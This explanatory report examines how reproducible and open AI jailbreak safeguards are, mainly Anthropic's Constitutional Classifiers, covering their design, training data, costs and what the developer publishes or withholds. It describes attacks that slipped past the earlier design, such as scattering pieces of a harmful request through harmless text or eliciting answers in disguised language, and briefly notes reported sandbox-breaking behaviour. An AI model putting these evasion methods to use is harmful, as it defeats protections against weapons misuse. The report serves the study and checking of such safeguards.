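# Reproducibility and Openness of AI Safeguards and Jailbreak Defences

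## What a jailbreak safeguard is and what it means to reproduce one

An AI safeguard is any measure that stops a deployed language model from giving harmful help. The safeguards with the highest stakes cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, where developers worry that a capable model could guide an untrained person through work that otherwise needs an expert. Developers outline how these safeguards work but rarely release the training data, the full written rules or the finished system, so outsiders must check published claims with incomplete information. More is public about Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic built to guard its Claude models, than about most deployed safeguards, but large gaps remain.

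### Two layers of protection

One layer of safeguards is refusal training, in which a developer trains the model itself to decline certain requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2025) gives the example of questions about producing biological or chemical weapons. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and refusal training alone stops few of the better ones. Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts and tested them on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had only its refusal training. The model blocked 14% of them, and adding classifiers raised this to over 95%. Both figures are Anthropic's own. The prompts were also deliberately hard, since Anthropic discarded any that failed even against a model with no refusal training, so the 14% is a poor guide to how the model handles everyday misuse.

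The other layer consists of classifiers around the model. A guard model is a separate model that labels prompts or answers as allowed or not allowed. It checks them against a safety policy, before or after the main model writes (*GLiGuard*, 2026). Llama Guard established this approach in 2023. According to *Opir* (2026), its developers further trained Llama 2-7B, a general-purpose language model, on a safety dataset sorted into six categories, so that it returned a verdict of safe or unsafe. Anthropic's first system had one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. The second version instead uses classifiers that judge the answer together with the prompt that produced it (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026).

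Anthropic uses mustard as an example of an allowed topic and mustard gas as an example of a prohibited one. Suppose a user asks for a mustard recipe in the two-classifier design. The input classifier gives the prompt a score, say 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The threshold is the score above which a classifier blocks, so if it is set at 0.5, the prompt goes through. The model does not refuse and starts writing. The output classifier scores the growing answer at every token (a word or piece of a word) and would cut it off if the score passed its own threshold. The score stays low, so the user gets the recipe. If the wording of the request had pushed the prompt's score to 0.6, the user would have got a refusal, which would be a false positive because the request was harmless.

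The false positive rate is the share of harmless traffic that a system wrongly blocks, and a robustness figure means little without it, since a classifier that blocks everything is perfectly robust. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, the technical paper behind Anthropic's announcement, report that their prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. A later version added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, measured on 5,000 conversations. For the 2026 system, Cunningham and colleagues give 0.05%. (These figures come from live traffic, a little of which may really be harmful, so they probably overstate the false positive rate slightly.)

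Much of the published evidence concerns universal jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues define one as a prompting approach, possibly automated, that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a domain and draws out highly detailed, specific answers. They focus on these because a non-expert cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one, needs help with many separate steps, and gains little from generalities, so a jailbreak that works once on one question does not provide enough help.

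Testers work from a fixed list of questions, and the pass mark varies. In Anthropic's first paid testing programme, a jailbreak had to answer all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Cunningham and colleagues used eight questions and changed "the vast majority" in the earlier definition of a universal jailbreak to "a majority". They also count attacks that answer more than five of the eight questions as "high-risk vulnerabilities". Checking the claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak requires knowing the question list and the pass mark.

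### What "constitution" means here

Anthropic uses the word "constitution" for three different things. For classifiers, it means the written list of permitted and forbidden content from which the developer generates training data. The example in Sharma and colleagues' paper covers chemical weapons. It lists a few forbidden categories and many harmless ones, including the chemistry of cooking and baking, and contains no guidance on how Claude should behave in general.

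Constitutional AI is an older method for training the assistant itself. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started with a helpful-only model, one trained to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests, and collected its answers to harmful prompts. They had the model criticise each answer against a principle drawn at random from a list of roughly ten and then rewrite it, and they trained the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model chose the better of two answers using similar principles, and those choices became the reward signal for more training. The classifiers are based on the same idea of turning written principles into training data, but the data are used to train a separate filter and do not change the assistant.

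The most recent use of the word "constitution" is in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a long document on the values and conduct the company wants Claude to have. Anthropic uses it in training and released the full text under a licence that lets anyone reuse it for any purpose. The document does not include the rules that decide what the classifiers block, so its release does not make the safeguards open.

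### Rerun, rebuild and outside test

"Reproducing a safeguard" could mean obtaining the same classifier or the same measured result, such as a rate of blocked attacks. Three kinds of check are relevant: a rerun, which repeats the work with the original materials; a rebuild, which recreates the system from its description; and an outside test, which attacks the deployed system without access to its materials.

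Science has standard words for most of this. ACM, the main professional society for computing, awards badges to papers whose results other people have confirmed, and ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* distinguishes three properties:

- Repeatability: researchers can reliably repeat their own computation.
- Reproducibility: an independent group can get the same result using the authors' own artifacts, meaning the software, scripts and data that the study used or produced.
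- Replicability: an independent group can get the same result using artifacts that it developed completely independently.

A developer who reruns its own pipeline is testing repeatability. An outsider who reruns it with the developer's files is testing reproducibility, and one who rebuilds the pipeline is testing replicability. ACM swapped its definitions of the last two terms in 2020 to match usage outside computing (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020), so older ACM texts may use them the other way round. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) makes a similar distinction, with reproducibility involving the original data and code and replicability involving new data.

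The outside test fits these definitions poorly. The tester works on the developer's own artifact but cannot inspect its internals, and brings new attacks and often a new grading method. A second round of attacks by a different team does not reproduce the classifier, but as a measurement of robustness it comes close to replication in the National Academies' sense, because it uses new data to answer the same question.

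A rerun can show whether the reported numbers follow from the materials. Exact agreement is unrealistic where training involves chance, and an earlier version of ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020) required only agreement within a tolerance, provided that the differences didn't change a paper's main claims. But a rerun also repeats any mistakes. The National Academies give the example of an undetected error in code, which produces the same wrong result the second time. A similar problem can arise in grading safeguards. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the most successful testers in their programme had mainly exploited the scoring method without really getting round the classifiers. Rescoring the same transcripts with the same grader would give the same inflated scores.

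A successful rebuild is stronger evidence for the method, because it shows that other people can make it work with a different base model and different data. It is weak evidence about the original system, because either system may have a vulnerability that the other lacks. A rebuild that performs worse than the original is even harder to interpret, because the original claim may have been too strong or the rebuilder may have missed something that the paper omits. Sharma and colleagues, for example, include an appendix of practical tips for reproducing their results, but leave out some details "to preserve system security". The National Academies note more generally that a single replication can neither conclusively refute a finding nor guarantee that it is correct.

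An outside test has the advantage of examining the system users actually face, including the software that connects the classifiers to the model. In the first testing programme, one report initially looked like a universal jailbreak but turned out to result from an implementation error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Retraining the classifier or building a new one would not have revealed this error.

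A break found this way shows that the tested version is vulnerable, but a failure to find one is much weaker evidence that it is secure. For an intermediate version of the 2026 system, Cunningham and colleagues report that no jailbreak from their bounty programme answered all the target questions at a level of detail similar to an unguarded model. In a footnote, they add that expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. A failure to find a jailbreak therefore has to be interpreted in light of who searched and how hard. The result can also become outdated, since a developer can retrain a classifier or change a threshold at any time.

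### The materials and who needs them

A safeguard of this type and its published scores depend on nine materials. The developer starts with written rules and writes generation prompts that ask a generator model for examples of each category. The generator is usually a helpful-only model, because an ordinary one would refuse to write many of the harmful examples. The developer filters and rewrites the output to make the training data. Training produces the weights (the numbers that make up the finished classifier), and the developer then chooses thresholds. Evaluation adds test questions, grading rubrics (lists of the harmful details that a full answer would contain) and transcripts of attacks.

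| Material | Rerun | Rebuild | Outside test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Originals | Own version, based on the published outline | Useful for knowing what the system should block |
| Generation prompts | Originals, unless the finished data are available | Own | Not needed |
| Generator model | Original, unless the finished data are available | Any model that will produce harmful examples | Not needed |
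| Training data | Originals | Own | Not needed |
| Weights | Originals, to repeat the evaluation without retraining | Own, from training | Not needed; access to the running system is enough |
| Thresholds | Originals | Own, set by the same rule | Not needed |
| Test questions | Originals | Originals, for comparable scores | Originals for comparable scores, otherwise own |
| Grading rubrics | Originals | Originals, for comparable scores | Originals for comparable scores, otherwise own |
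| Attack transcripts | Originals | Originals as a shared test set, or new attacks | New attacks |

The outside test takes little to start, but its result is harder to compare with the developer's. Anthropic scores an answer against a helpful-only model's answer to the same question, and in its testing programmes it counted an answer as harmful if it reached at least half that model's score. Developers normally keep helpful-only models internal. A tester without one, and without the rubrics made from its answers, can show that the system gave dangerous information but cannot score that information on the developer's scale.

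Thresholds are the only material that a rebuilder would not want to copy, because a score of 0.5 can mean different things in different classifiers. A rebuilder can instead reuse the rule for setting them. For example, Cunningham and colleagues calibrated several of their systems to refuse or flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT.

### Why open weights are not enough

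Some guard models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters. An outsider can run one on their own traffic, measure its false positive rate, and attack it for as long as they like without asking permission. If the test set is also public, they can repeat the published evaluation.

Someone who has only a classifier's weights cannot repeat the work that produced it, because the weights are the end product of that work. The National Academies' definition of computational reproducibility also requires the input data and code, and they note that a paper's methods section does not convey enough for complex computations on large volumes of data. Systematic attempts to reproduce computational results across several fields failed more than half the time, mostly because of insufficient detail about data, code and workflow. The detail available varies between guard models. *Opir*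 names the collections behind AprielGuard's training mixture (Salad-Bench, WildGuardMix and a set of jailbreak prompts gathered in the wild), so someone rebuilding that model could at least start from those.

Missing training data also weaken the evaluation, even for someone who has the weights. Sharma and colleagues tested their classifiers on 5,681 jailbreak attempts built with techniques that they had kept out of the rewriting step in training. Because of that separation, the result suggests that the classifiers can handle kinds of attack they did not train on. An outsider with the weights and the test set could confirm the score, but would also need the training data, or at least a full list of the rewriting techniques, to confirm the separation. The score alone is not enough, because a classifier that trained on attacks very similar to the test could score as well as one that generalises.

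Newer designs add another obstacle. The 2026 system includes probes, small classifiers that take the guarded model's internal activations as input. These activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes while it generates text. A probe cannot run without them, so publishing the probe's weights for a closed model such as Claude would not let outsiders use it unless Anthropic also gave them access to the model's activations.

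## What developers have published about their classifiers and what they have withheld

Anthropic has described its classifiers in two technical papers, from January 2025 and January 2026. Together they give the architecture, the training loss, the compute needed to run the classifiers and one complete example of the written rules. An engineer could write most of the training code from the papers. They omit the training data, the trained classifiers and the rules behind the main red-teaming results, and anyone rebuilding the classifiers would also have to guess some smaller settings.

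### The 2025 design

Both classifiers in the 2025 system are language models that Anthropic fine-tuned, or trained further on one narrow task. The input classifier works by ordinary text prediction. Sharma and colleagues put the user's prompt inside a fixed set of instructions, called a prompt wrapper, that ends partway through the sentence stating the verdict. The model predicts how that sentence continues, so the probability of the harmful ending can serve as the score.

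The output classifier has a harder task because Claude streams its answers, showing users the text as the model writes it. A classifier that judged only finished answers would have to hold each one back until it was complete. Sharma and colleagues gave the output classifier a value head, a small extra layer that converts the classifier's internal state at each token into a single number. They trained it to predict, from the text so far, whether the complete answer would be harmful.

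For an answer of $T$ tokens, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}} + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}(y, p_{T'})$$

The label $y$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and $p_{T'}$ is the predicted probability of harm after $T'$ tokens. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$ is binary cross-entropy, which equals $-\ln p$ for a harmful answer and $-\ln(1-p)$ for a harmless one, so it is large for a confident wrong prediction and close to zero for a confident right one. Because the loss sums over all positions, it trains the classifier to predict the final label from the first token onwards. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the next token. It serves as a regulariser, a term that discourages overfitting, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

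There are two natural choices for $p_{T'}$. One is the direct score, which is whatever the value head gives at the current token. The other is the running maximum, the highest score so far. The running maximum is closer to how the system behaves in use, since an answer that the system has stopped stays stopped, however innocent the next words would have been. But it makes training less stable, because only the highest-scoring token receives a correction. Sharma and colleagues start with the direct score and move gradually to the running maximum:

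$$p_{T'} = (1-\omega)\, s_{T'} + \omega \max_{\tau \le T'} s_\tau$$

Here $s$ is the direct score, and $\omega$ rises linearly from 0, reaching 1 three-quarters of the way through training. Suppose the value head gives four tokens scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.3.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training, $\omega = 0$ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Equal mix, $\omega = 0.5$ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.55 |
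| Late in training, $\omega = 1$ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Only the last token's value changes. At an equal mix it becomes 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55. If the answer is harmless, the cross-entropy at that token rises from 0.36 to 0.80 and then to 1.61 as training proceeds, so a single false spike also raises the loss at every later position. If the answer is harmful, the cross-entropy falls from 1.20 to 0.60 and then to 0.22, so training puts less pressure on the classifier to keep its score high once it has caught the problem. With a threshold of 0.5, the deployed system would have cut this answer off at the third token whether or not it was harmful.

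When a classifier stops an answer partway through, the user may already have seen the harmful part. Sharma and colleagues checked this on 10,000 full outputs from jailbreak attempts, of which the system blocked 96.7%. They took each answer the output classifier had blocked and cut it off at the token where the classifier's score first passed the threshold. A language model then compared each shortened answer with an unguarded one and judged 117 of the shortened answers harmful, or 1.17% of the attempts.

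Sharma and colleagues also report design choices that they tested, which would save anyone rebuilding the classifiers some expensive experiments. Text prediction gave better results than a value head for both classifiers, and they kept the value head on the output side only because it made streaming simpler. Classifiers that started from a base model, which has no training as an assistant, did better than those that started from a finished assistant or a helpful-only model. They attribute this to assistant training, which they say leaves a model with a concept of harm that conflicts with the narrower definition in the rules. Bigger classifiers, more training data and more kinds of augmentation all generally helped.

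Adding training data generated from the list of harmless topics had the largest effect, improving robustness by over 40%. These examples contain no attacks, but they help the classifier distinguish school chemistry from weapons chemistry. The developer sets the threshold so that the system blocks only a small share of harmless requests. A classifier that confuses the two kinds of chemistry needs a very lenient threshold to meet that limit, which lets more attacks through.

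### What the 2025 system cost

Sharma and colleagues estimate from token counts and list prices that running the classifiers adds 23.7% to costs, one of the few headline figures that an outsider can recalculate. The 1,000 Claude.ai exchanges they sampled averaged about 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens. At Anthropic's list prices in early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, or about 6.7 cents for the average exchange. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smaller model behind both classifiers, cost $0.80 per million input tokens. Having it read the input and output once each adds about 1.6 cents, or 23.8% when calculated from the unrounded amounts. Nearly all of the extra cost comes from reading the long input a second time, so the percentage would be different for an application with short prompts. The estimate also assumes that the output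 classifier runs once on the finished answer, without streaming.

The increase of 0.38 percentage points in refusals amounts to only about 19 extra refusals in the sample. More importantly, the classifiers in that measurement covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same improved method to the broader CBRN rules from their red-teaming programme, the false positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%. That is far below the prototype's 44% but more than four times the figure in the abstract.

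An average over all traffic also doesn't show which users are wrongly blocked most often. The chemical-weapons system wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level set. It blocked 3.4% of ordinary users' chemistry questions from WildChat, on top of the 3.6% that Claude itself refused. Sharma and colleagues think better classifiers will fix much of this, and they found that larger classifiers made fewer errors on both MMLU and GPQA at the same level of robustness.

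### The 2026 design

Cunningham and colleagues began by testing the two-classifier design further and found two types of attack that got past it. In one, the attacker scatters pieces of a harmful request through a longer, innocent-looking text, which the input classifier may pass. In the other, the attacker gets the model to answer in disguised language, and an output classifier without access to the prompt can't always identify what the answer is about.

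Cunningham and colleagues' remedy is the exchange classifier, which scores the prompt and then keeps scoring as the answer is generated, always taking the prompt into account. It needed no special training because they used their standard input classifier and let it continue into the answer. This improved robustness, but it replaced a smaller output classifier with a model the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku and increased compute by half.

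Cunningham and colleagues arranged the classifiers in a cascade to reduce compute. The first classifier screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a better one that uses more compute. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because a flag only triggers a second check. The first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, though much of that saving came from other changes. The newer model in the second stage alone accounted for a threefold reduction, and Cunningham and colleagues also mention "inference pipeline optimizations", which they do not describe.

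The last step replaces the lightweight classifier with a probe, which uses activations that Claude has already computed while writing. For each token, a linear probe multiplies the activations by learned weights and adds the results to give a logit, an unbounded score that a standard formula converts to a probability. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the saving in computation with Google's open Gemma models. A probe on every layer of a large Gemma model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion.

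A probe's score can jump from token to token, so Cunningham and colleagues average the logits over a sliding window, 16 tokens long in training. In the earlier example, the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.3 correspond to logits of about −2.20, −1.39, 1.39 and −0.85. A window of four tokens gives a mean of −0.76, or a probability of 0.32. The score of 0.8 would have stopped the answer under the 2025 design, but the average is below a threshold of 0.5, which only a run of high scores would reach. In deployment they use an exponential moving average, which gives recent tokens more weight and needs only one stored number between tokens.

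They also changed the loss. Each token's cross-entropy now has a weight that depends on its smoothed logit $\bar z_t$:

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

The constant $\tau$, set to 1, controls how sharply the weights differ. If two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful, they have opposite labels, so an unweighted loss would push the score for the shared opening towards 0.5. With the weights, a token with a logit of −2 counts about 1/55 as much as one with a logit of 2, so the probe can score the opening as harmless without much penalty. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange still gets a high weight. In tests on probes, this loss with smoothing did better than the 2025 paper's running maximum, including the gradual version.

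In the production system, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. For that traffic, the final logit is 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Suppose the probe gives a logit of 1 (a probability of 0.73) and the classifier gives −2 (a probability of 0.12). The combined logit is −0.35, or a probability of 0.41, so at a threshold of 0.5 the user would get the answer even though the probe's own probability is above the threshold.

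### Reading the 40-fold saving and the 0.05%

Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems, including their own new implementation of the 2025 design.

| System | Compute, relative to the two-classifier design | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Two classifiers (2025 design, new implementation) | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% |
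| Cascade with probe (production system) | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The "40x" reduction in the abstract compares the production system with the exchange classifier, which used the most compute of the four. Compared with the two-classifier design, the reduction is about 29-fold, to roughly 3.5% of the compute. This agrees with the "~1% additional compute cost" in Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, the company's summary for general readers. If the 2025 classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run Claude, 3.5% of that is about 0.8%.

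The fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% is a weaker comparison. The new implementation of the old design already refused only 0.073% of queries, so the new architecture cannot explain most of the drop. Some of it may come from the unit of measurement. Sharma and colleagues sampled whole conversations, while Cunningham and colleagues report a share of queries, so a long conversation with one blocked query counts fully in the first measure and only fractionally in the second. The rules and thresholds also changed, and the four systems guarded different Claude models, which may attract different users. In the table, adding the probe slightly raised refusals, from 0.036% to 0.050%, but it reduced compute and improved robustness.

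The 0.05% figure comes from a shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. In a shadow deployment, a system normally scores live traffic without acting on it. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the measurement because the traffic is private. The nearest public equivalent is the refusal rate on WildChat, but Cunningham and colleagues fixed that rate in advance for several of their classifiers, so outsiders cannot judge the quality of those classifiers from it alone.

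### What is public and what is missing

Sharma and colleagues say in a footnote that they left out details for security, but the footnote does not list them. Someone rebuilding the classifiers who finds a gap therefore can't know whether Anthropic left out something important or something minor.

| Material | Published | Withheld or described only in part |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | A full example for chemical weapons | The CBRN rules for the red-teaming programmes in both papers |
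| Architecture | Both designs, with most of the underlying models named | The unnamed "internal" models behind some smaller classifiers; the pipeline optimisations |
| Training loss | Formulas for the output classifier and the probe, with the probe's main settings | The value of $\lambda$ |
| Prompt wrappers | The input classifier's wrapper for chemical weapons | Wrappers for the CBRN versions |
| Training data | The kinds of data, and the relative effect of using more | The data and their absolute size |
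| Augmentations | Examples of the main kinds | The full list |
| Thresholds | The rules for choosing them | Their values |
| Practical advice | Tips and lessons in both papers | Whatever the security footnote covers |
| Weights | The mix of probe and classifier scores in the production system | The classifiers and probes themselves |

The forbidden categories in the example constitution cover acquiring, producing, formulating and delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals, and evading the controls on their supply. The harmless part has three lists: harmless chemistry, harmless topics outside chemistry, and harmful topics outside chemistry, such as counterfeiting money and phishing. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse requests on that last list too, but Sharma and colleagues trained this classifier to let them pass because its purpose is narrower. If someone rebuilt the classifier and tested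 it on a general set of harmful requests, it would miss most of them, but that would not mean the rebuild had failed.

The published rules also don't cover everything the classifier blocks. The prompt wrapper adds an instruction to flag unintelligible text and any attempt to teach the model a cipher or private language, even if the hidden message is harmless. Neither appears in the list of harmful chemistry topics. Someone who rebuilt the classifier from the constitution without the wrapper would get one that blocks different text, probably with fewer false positives and more missed attacks.

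Sharma and colleagues used a different constitution for the main red-teaming test of 2025, in which testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more. Their appendix on system details describes its subject only as "dangerous scientific knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction". Cunningham and colleagues likewise say that their rules concern CBRN weapons but do not print them. Outsiders can therefore read the rules for the system that Anthropic tested automatically, but not the rules behind either headline result with human testers. This is the most important gap in the table for anyone interpreting those results, because readers cannot check whether a given borderline answer counted as forbidden.

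The papers don't give the absolute size of their training sets. Sharma and colleagues plot how performance improves with more data, but only in relative units, and they ran their augmentation experiment with a quarter of the reference amount. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on about 25% of their "full exchange dataset" and found that more examples didn't help. That finding is useful, but without the size of the full dataset, someone rebuilding the classifier can't tell whether they would need thousands of examples or millions.

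Other gaps are small and probably matter little. The section that introduces the 2025 loss gives no value for $\lambda$, but someone rebuilding the classifier could try several values and keep the best. The two papers also differ on the move to the running maximum. Sharma and colleagues write that $\omega$ reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training, while Cunningham and colleagues, who borrowed the idea for a comparison with their probes, describe it as rising throughout. The unpublished thresholds matter even less, because the 2025 paper gives the rule for choosing them. Sharma and colleagues chose the pair that caught the most jailbreaks while adding no more than 0.5 percentage points of false positives on multi-turn WildChat conversations. They allowed up to 5% false positives on single questions from WildChat and an increase of up to 5 percentage points on OR-Bench, a public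 set of harmless requests that models tend to refuse.

Unlike the other omissions, withholding the weights has a plausible reason besides security. Anthropic built these classifiers by fine-tuning Claude models, and a fine-tuned model usually stays close to the original, so releasing a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5 would give away much of that model. A developer in this position could comfortably release a classifier only if it trained one from an open-weight model, and that would not be the classifier it actually uses.

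Some of the practical tips look valuable. Sharma and colleagues warn that even helpful-only models sometimes refuse or go off topic, and that leaving such answers in the training data damages the classifier. They also found that poor examples of attacks can be worse than none. For the chemical-weapons system, they dropped the data from automated red teaming because its supposedly harmless examples were too close to the forbidden topics. They say they did not test all of this advice in controlled experiments. Cunningham and colleagues share lessons from deployment, mostly about engineering. For instance, they found it faster to recompute Claude's activations during training than to save them and read them back.

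The two papers therefore disclose more about procedure than about content. Cunningham and colleagues report to two decimal places how they weight probe and classifier scores, but they publish none of the rules that those scores are used to enforce. An outside group could follow the procedure with its own rules and data to learn whether the method works, but it would learn much less about whether Claude's own classifiers block the right things.

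### What the system cards add

Both papers describe systems on models that Anthropic has since replaced. For current models, the main public source is the system card, a document in which a developer reports a model's test results and safeguards at release. System cards are more up to date than the papers but serve a different purpose, and Anthropic's recent summaries cover what the classifiers block and how cautious they are.

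The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with two levels of safeguards. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has more permissive safeguards, and direct access to it is limited to vetted users. Anthropic says that Fable's cyber safeguards allow users to look for vulnerabilities in source code. It also says that it deliberately blocks some harmless requests, having chosen a wider safety margin while it works on the classifiers because the model is more capable. It expects Fable 5.1's classifiers to trigger more often than those on Claude Opus 5, but less often than those on Fable 5 at launch.

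In the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from 22 September, Anthropic similarly says that the cyber safeguards enforce the same policy as on Opus 5, that they are about as robust as Fable 5.1's, and that the safety margin is temporarily wider. It also says it has found no evidence of a "critical-severity jailbreak". These summaries state the comparisons in words, whereas the 2026 paper gives a refusal rate for each system. Readers will find it hard to check that one classifier is about as robust as another if they don't know how robust the other one was.

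Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. The company says that the safeguards are as robust as before. These figures are relative changes, so they can't be compared with the 0.05% from the 2026 paper. They also count all blocks, whether or not the request was harmless, so the 55% fall could reflect fewer false positives, as Anthropic's claim about robustness implies, or more harmful requests that the classifier missed.

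Help Net Security also reports that when Fable's classifiers block a request in cybersecurity or biology, an older model answers instead (Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, Opus 5 for biology). In the 2025 design, a blocked request was refused. A tester who counted only refusals on Fable 5.2 would miss these blocks unless the interface showed which model had answered.

Different Claude models also run different classifiers at the same time. Anthropic (2026) says on its Transparency Hub, which briefly summarises each model, that Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 have the same chemical and biological filters as Opus 5. Opus 5.5 has broader filters, which also restrict some biology research that could be used for good or harm. An outside test of "Claude's safeguards" therefore needs to name the model and the date. The Hub refers readers to the company's latest risk report for more detail on Sonnet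 5.5's safeguards. The table of contents of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists a section called "Redaction scope and transparency" under changes to the company's safety policy.

The classifiers in the papers are also only part of the protection. In a safeguards plan that was online by May 2025, Anthropic lists more powerful offline classifiers that look for jailbreaks and attempted jailbreaks outside the live exchange, which even a perfect copy of the real-time classifier would leave out. Anthropic also says in the plan that some users can have access without the blocking classifiers.

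The first stage of OpenAI's published design classifies content by topic, while Anthropic's detects jailbreak attempts. Cunningham and colleagues quote the 2025 GPT-5 system card, which describes OpenAI's first stage as "a fast, topical classifier model" that determines whether content relates to biology. If it does, a second classifier that uses more compute runs. OpenAI's first stage is easier to rebuild because anyone can collect examples of biology and non-biology from public text, whereas a jailbreak detector must be trained on harmful examples. The second stage would need harmful examples in both designs.

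OpenAI's newer documents present its classifiers as part of a wider system. *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) says that the company's model Astra needs stronger safeguards because it has reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) has separate sections on safeguards and on threat modelling, the analysis of who might misuse a model and how. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published a day later, lists blocking safeguards alongside alignment training, sandboxing (running a model in a closed environment) and monitoring.

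Developers also decide whether to tell users that a safeguard exists. In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 with a measure that made the model less useful for building competing frontier models. A Hacker News commenter quoted a passage from the original system card stating that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user", unlike those for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Anthropic had disclosed the measure in the card, but a user who got a poor answer could not have known why. Two days after the release, Anthropic noted in the changelog of its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that an earlier version had described the initial form of these safeguards.

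Anthropic reversed its decision to use invisible safeguards after complaints. LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash*, from a minor news site, quotes the company as saying that it had chosen them because it could target them narrowly and ship them quickly with very few false positives, and that this was "the wrong tradeoff". By the same account, Anthropic said that visible safeguards are easier to get round, so the classifier has to block more widely to remain effective. It also warned that more legitimate machine-learning work would trigger the classifier while the company made adjustments.

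## How the synthetic training data are made and why outsiders struggle to remake them

The architecture and loss function of Constitutional Classifiers are public, so a team rebuilding them would spend much of its effort on the training data. Language models write most of these data, which makes the process fast for a developer with the right models. Sharma and colleagues used it to fix weaknesses during development without collecting new examples by hand. Outsiders know the general procedure but lack its main tool, a model that will write detailed harmful text on request.

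### From rules to training examples

The pipeline that Sharma and colleagues describe breaks down into seven steps.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What an outsider lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | A judgement about which knowledge is dangerous | Lists of harmful and harmless categories | The CBRN rules (the chemical-weapons example is public) |
| Queries | The categories | Questions that span them | A helpful-only model and the instructions it received |
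| Answers | The questions | A harmful and a harmless answer to each | The helpful-only model |
| Refusal filter | Questions and answers | The same set with most refusals gone | The filter's instructions and its error rate |
| Augmentation | The filtered examples | Translations, paraphrases and other variants | The full list of augmentations |
| Automated red teaming | Forbidden questions and descriptions of known attacks | New attacks, some of them long or spread over several turns | The helpful-only model |
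| Benign pool | Text from outside contractors | Ordinary harmless examples | The text itself, though public conversations could replace it |

The published rules are short. The chemical-weapons example gives a name and a few phrases for each harmful category. The harmless half includes "very basic or vague information" about chemical weapons, but the rules do not specify where vague information ends and harmful detail begins. Much depends on what the generator writes when the developer asks for a harmful answer. Two teams could therefore start from the same rules and train classifiers that draw the line in different places.

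Asking for both a harmful and a harmless answer to the same question is probably important for the output classifier, which isn't given the question in the 2025 design. If every training answer about some chemical were harmful, the classifier could learn to flag the chemical's name. When the training data also include a harmless answer about that chemical, the classifier has to learn what makes the harmful answer dangerous.

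Augmentation creates more examples by rewriting existing ones, but a rewritten example can keep its label only if its meaning stays the same. Sharma and colleagues checked this on their test prompts by having a helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer both the original prompt and the rewritten one. They dropped the rewrite if the two answers overlapped too little. An outsider could run the same check with another model, but couldn't compare the answers if that model refused either prompt.

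Automated red teaming is the easiest step to omit. Training on the attacks it generates improved the classifiers in Anthropic's first bounty programme, but the later chemical-weapons system did without them, so someone rebuilding that system could too. Rebuilding the earlier system, which human testers attacked, would require this step and a helpful-only model to write the attacks and confirm that they work.

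Sharma and colleagues note that none of the benign pool came from production traffic, so a team without millions of users is not at a disadvantage in remaking it. For the bounty system, they used preference data, in which people compare a model's answers, and several public datasets of this kind exist.

### What the harmless rules and more data contribute

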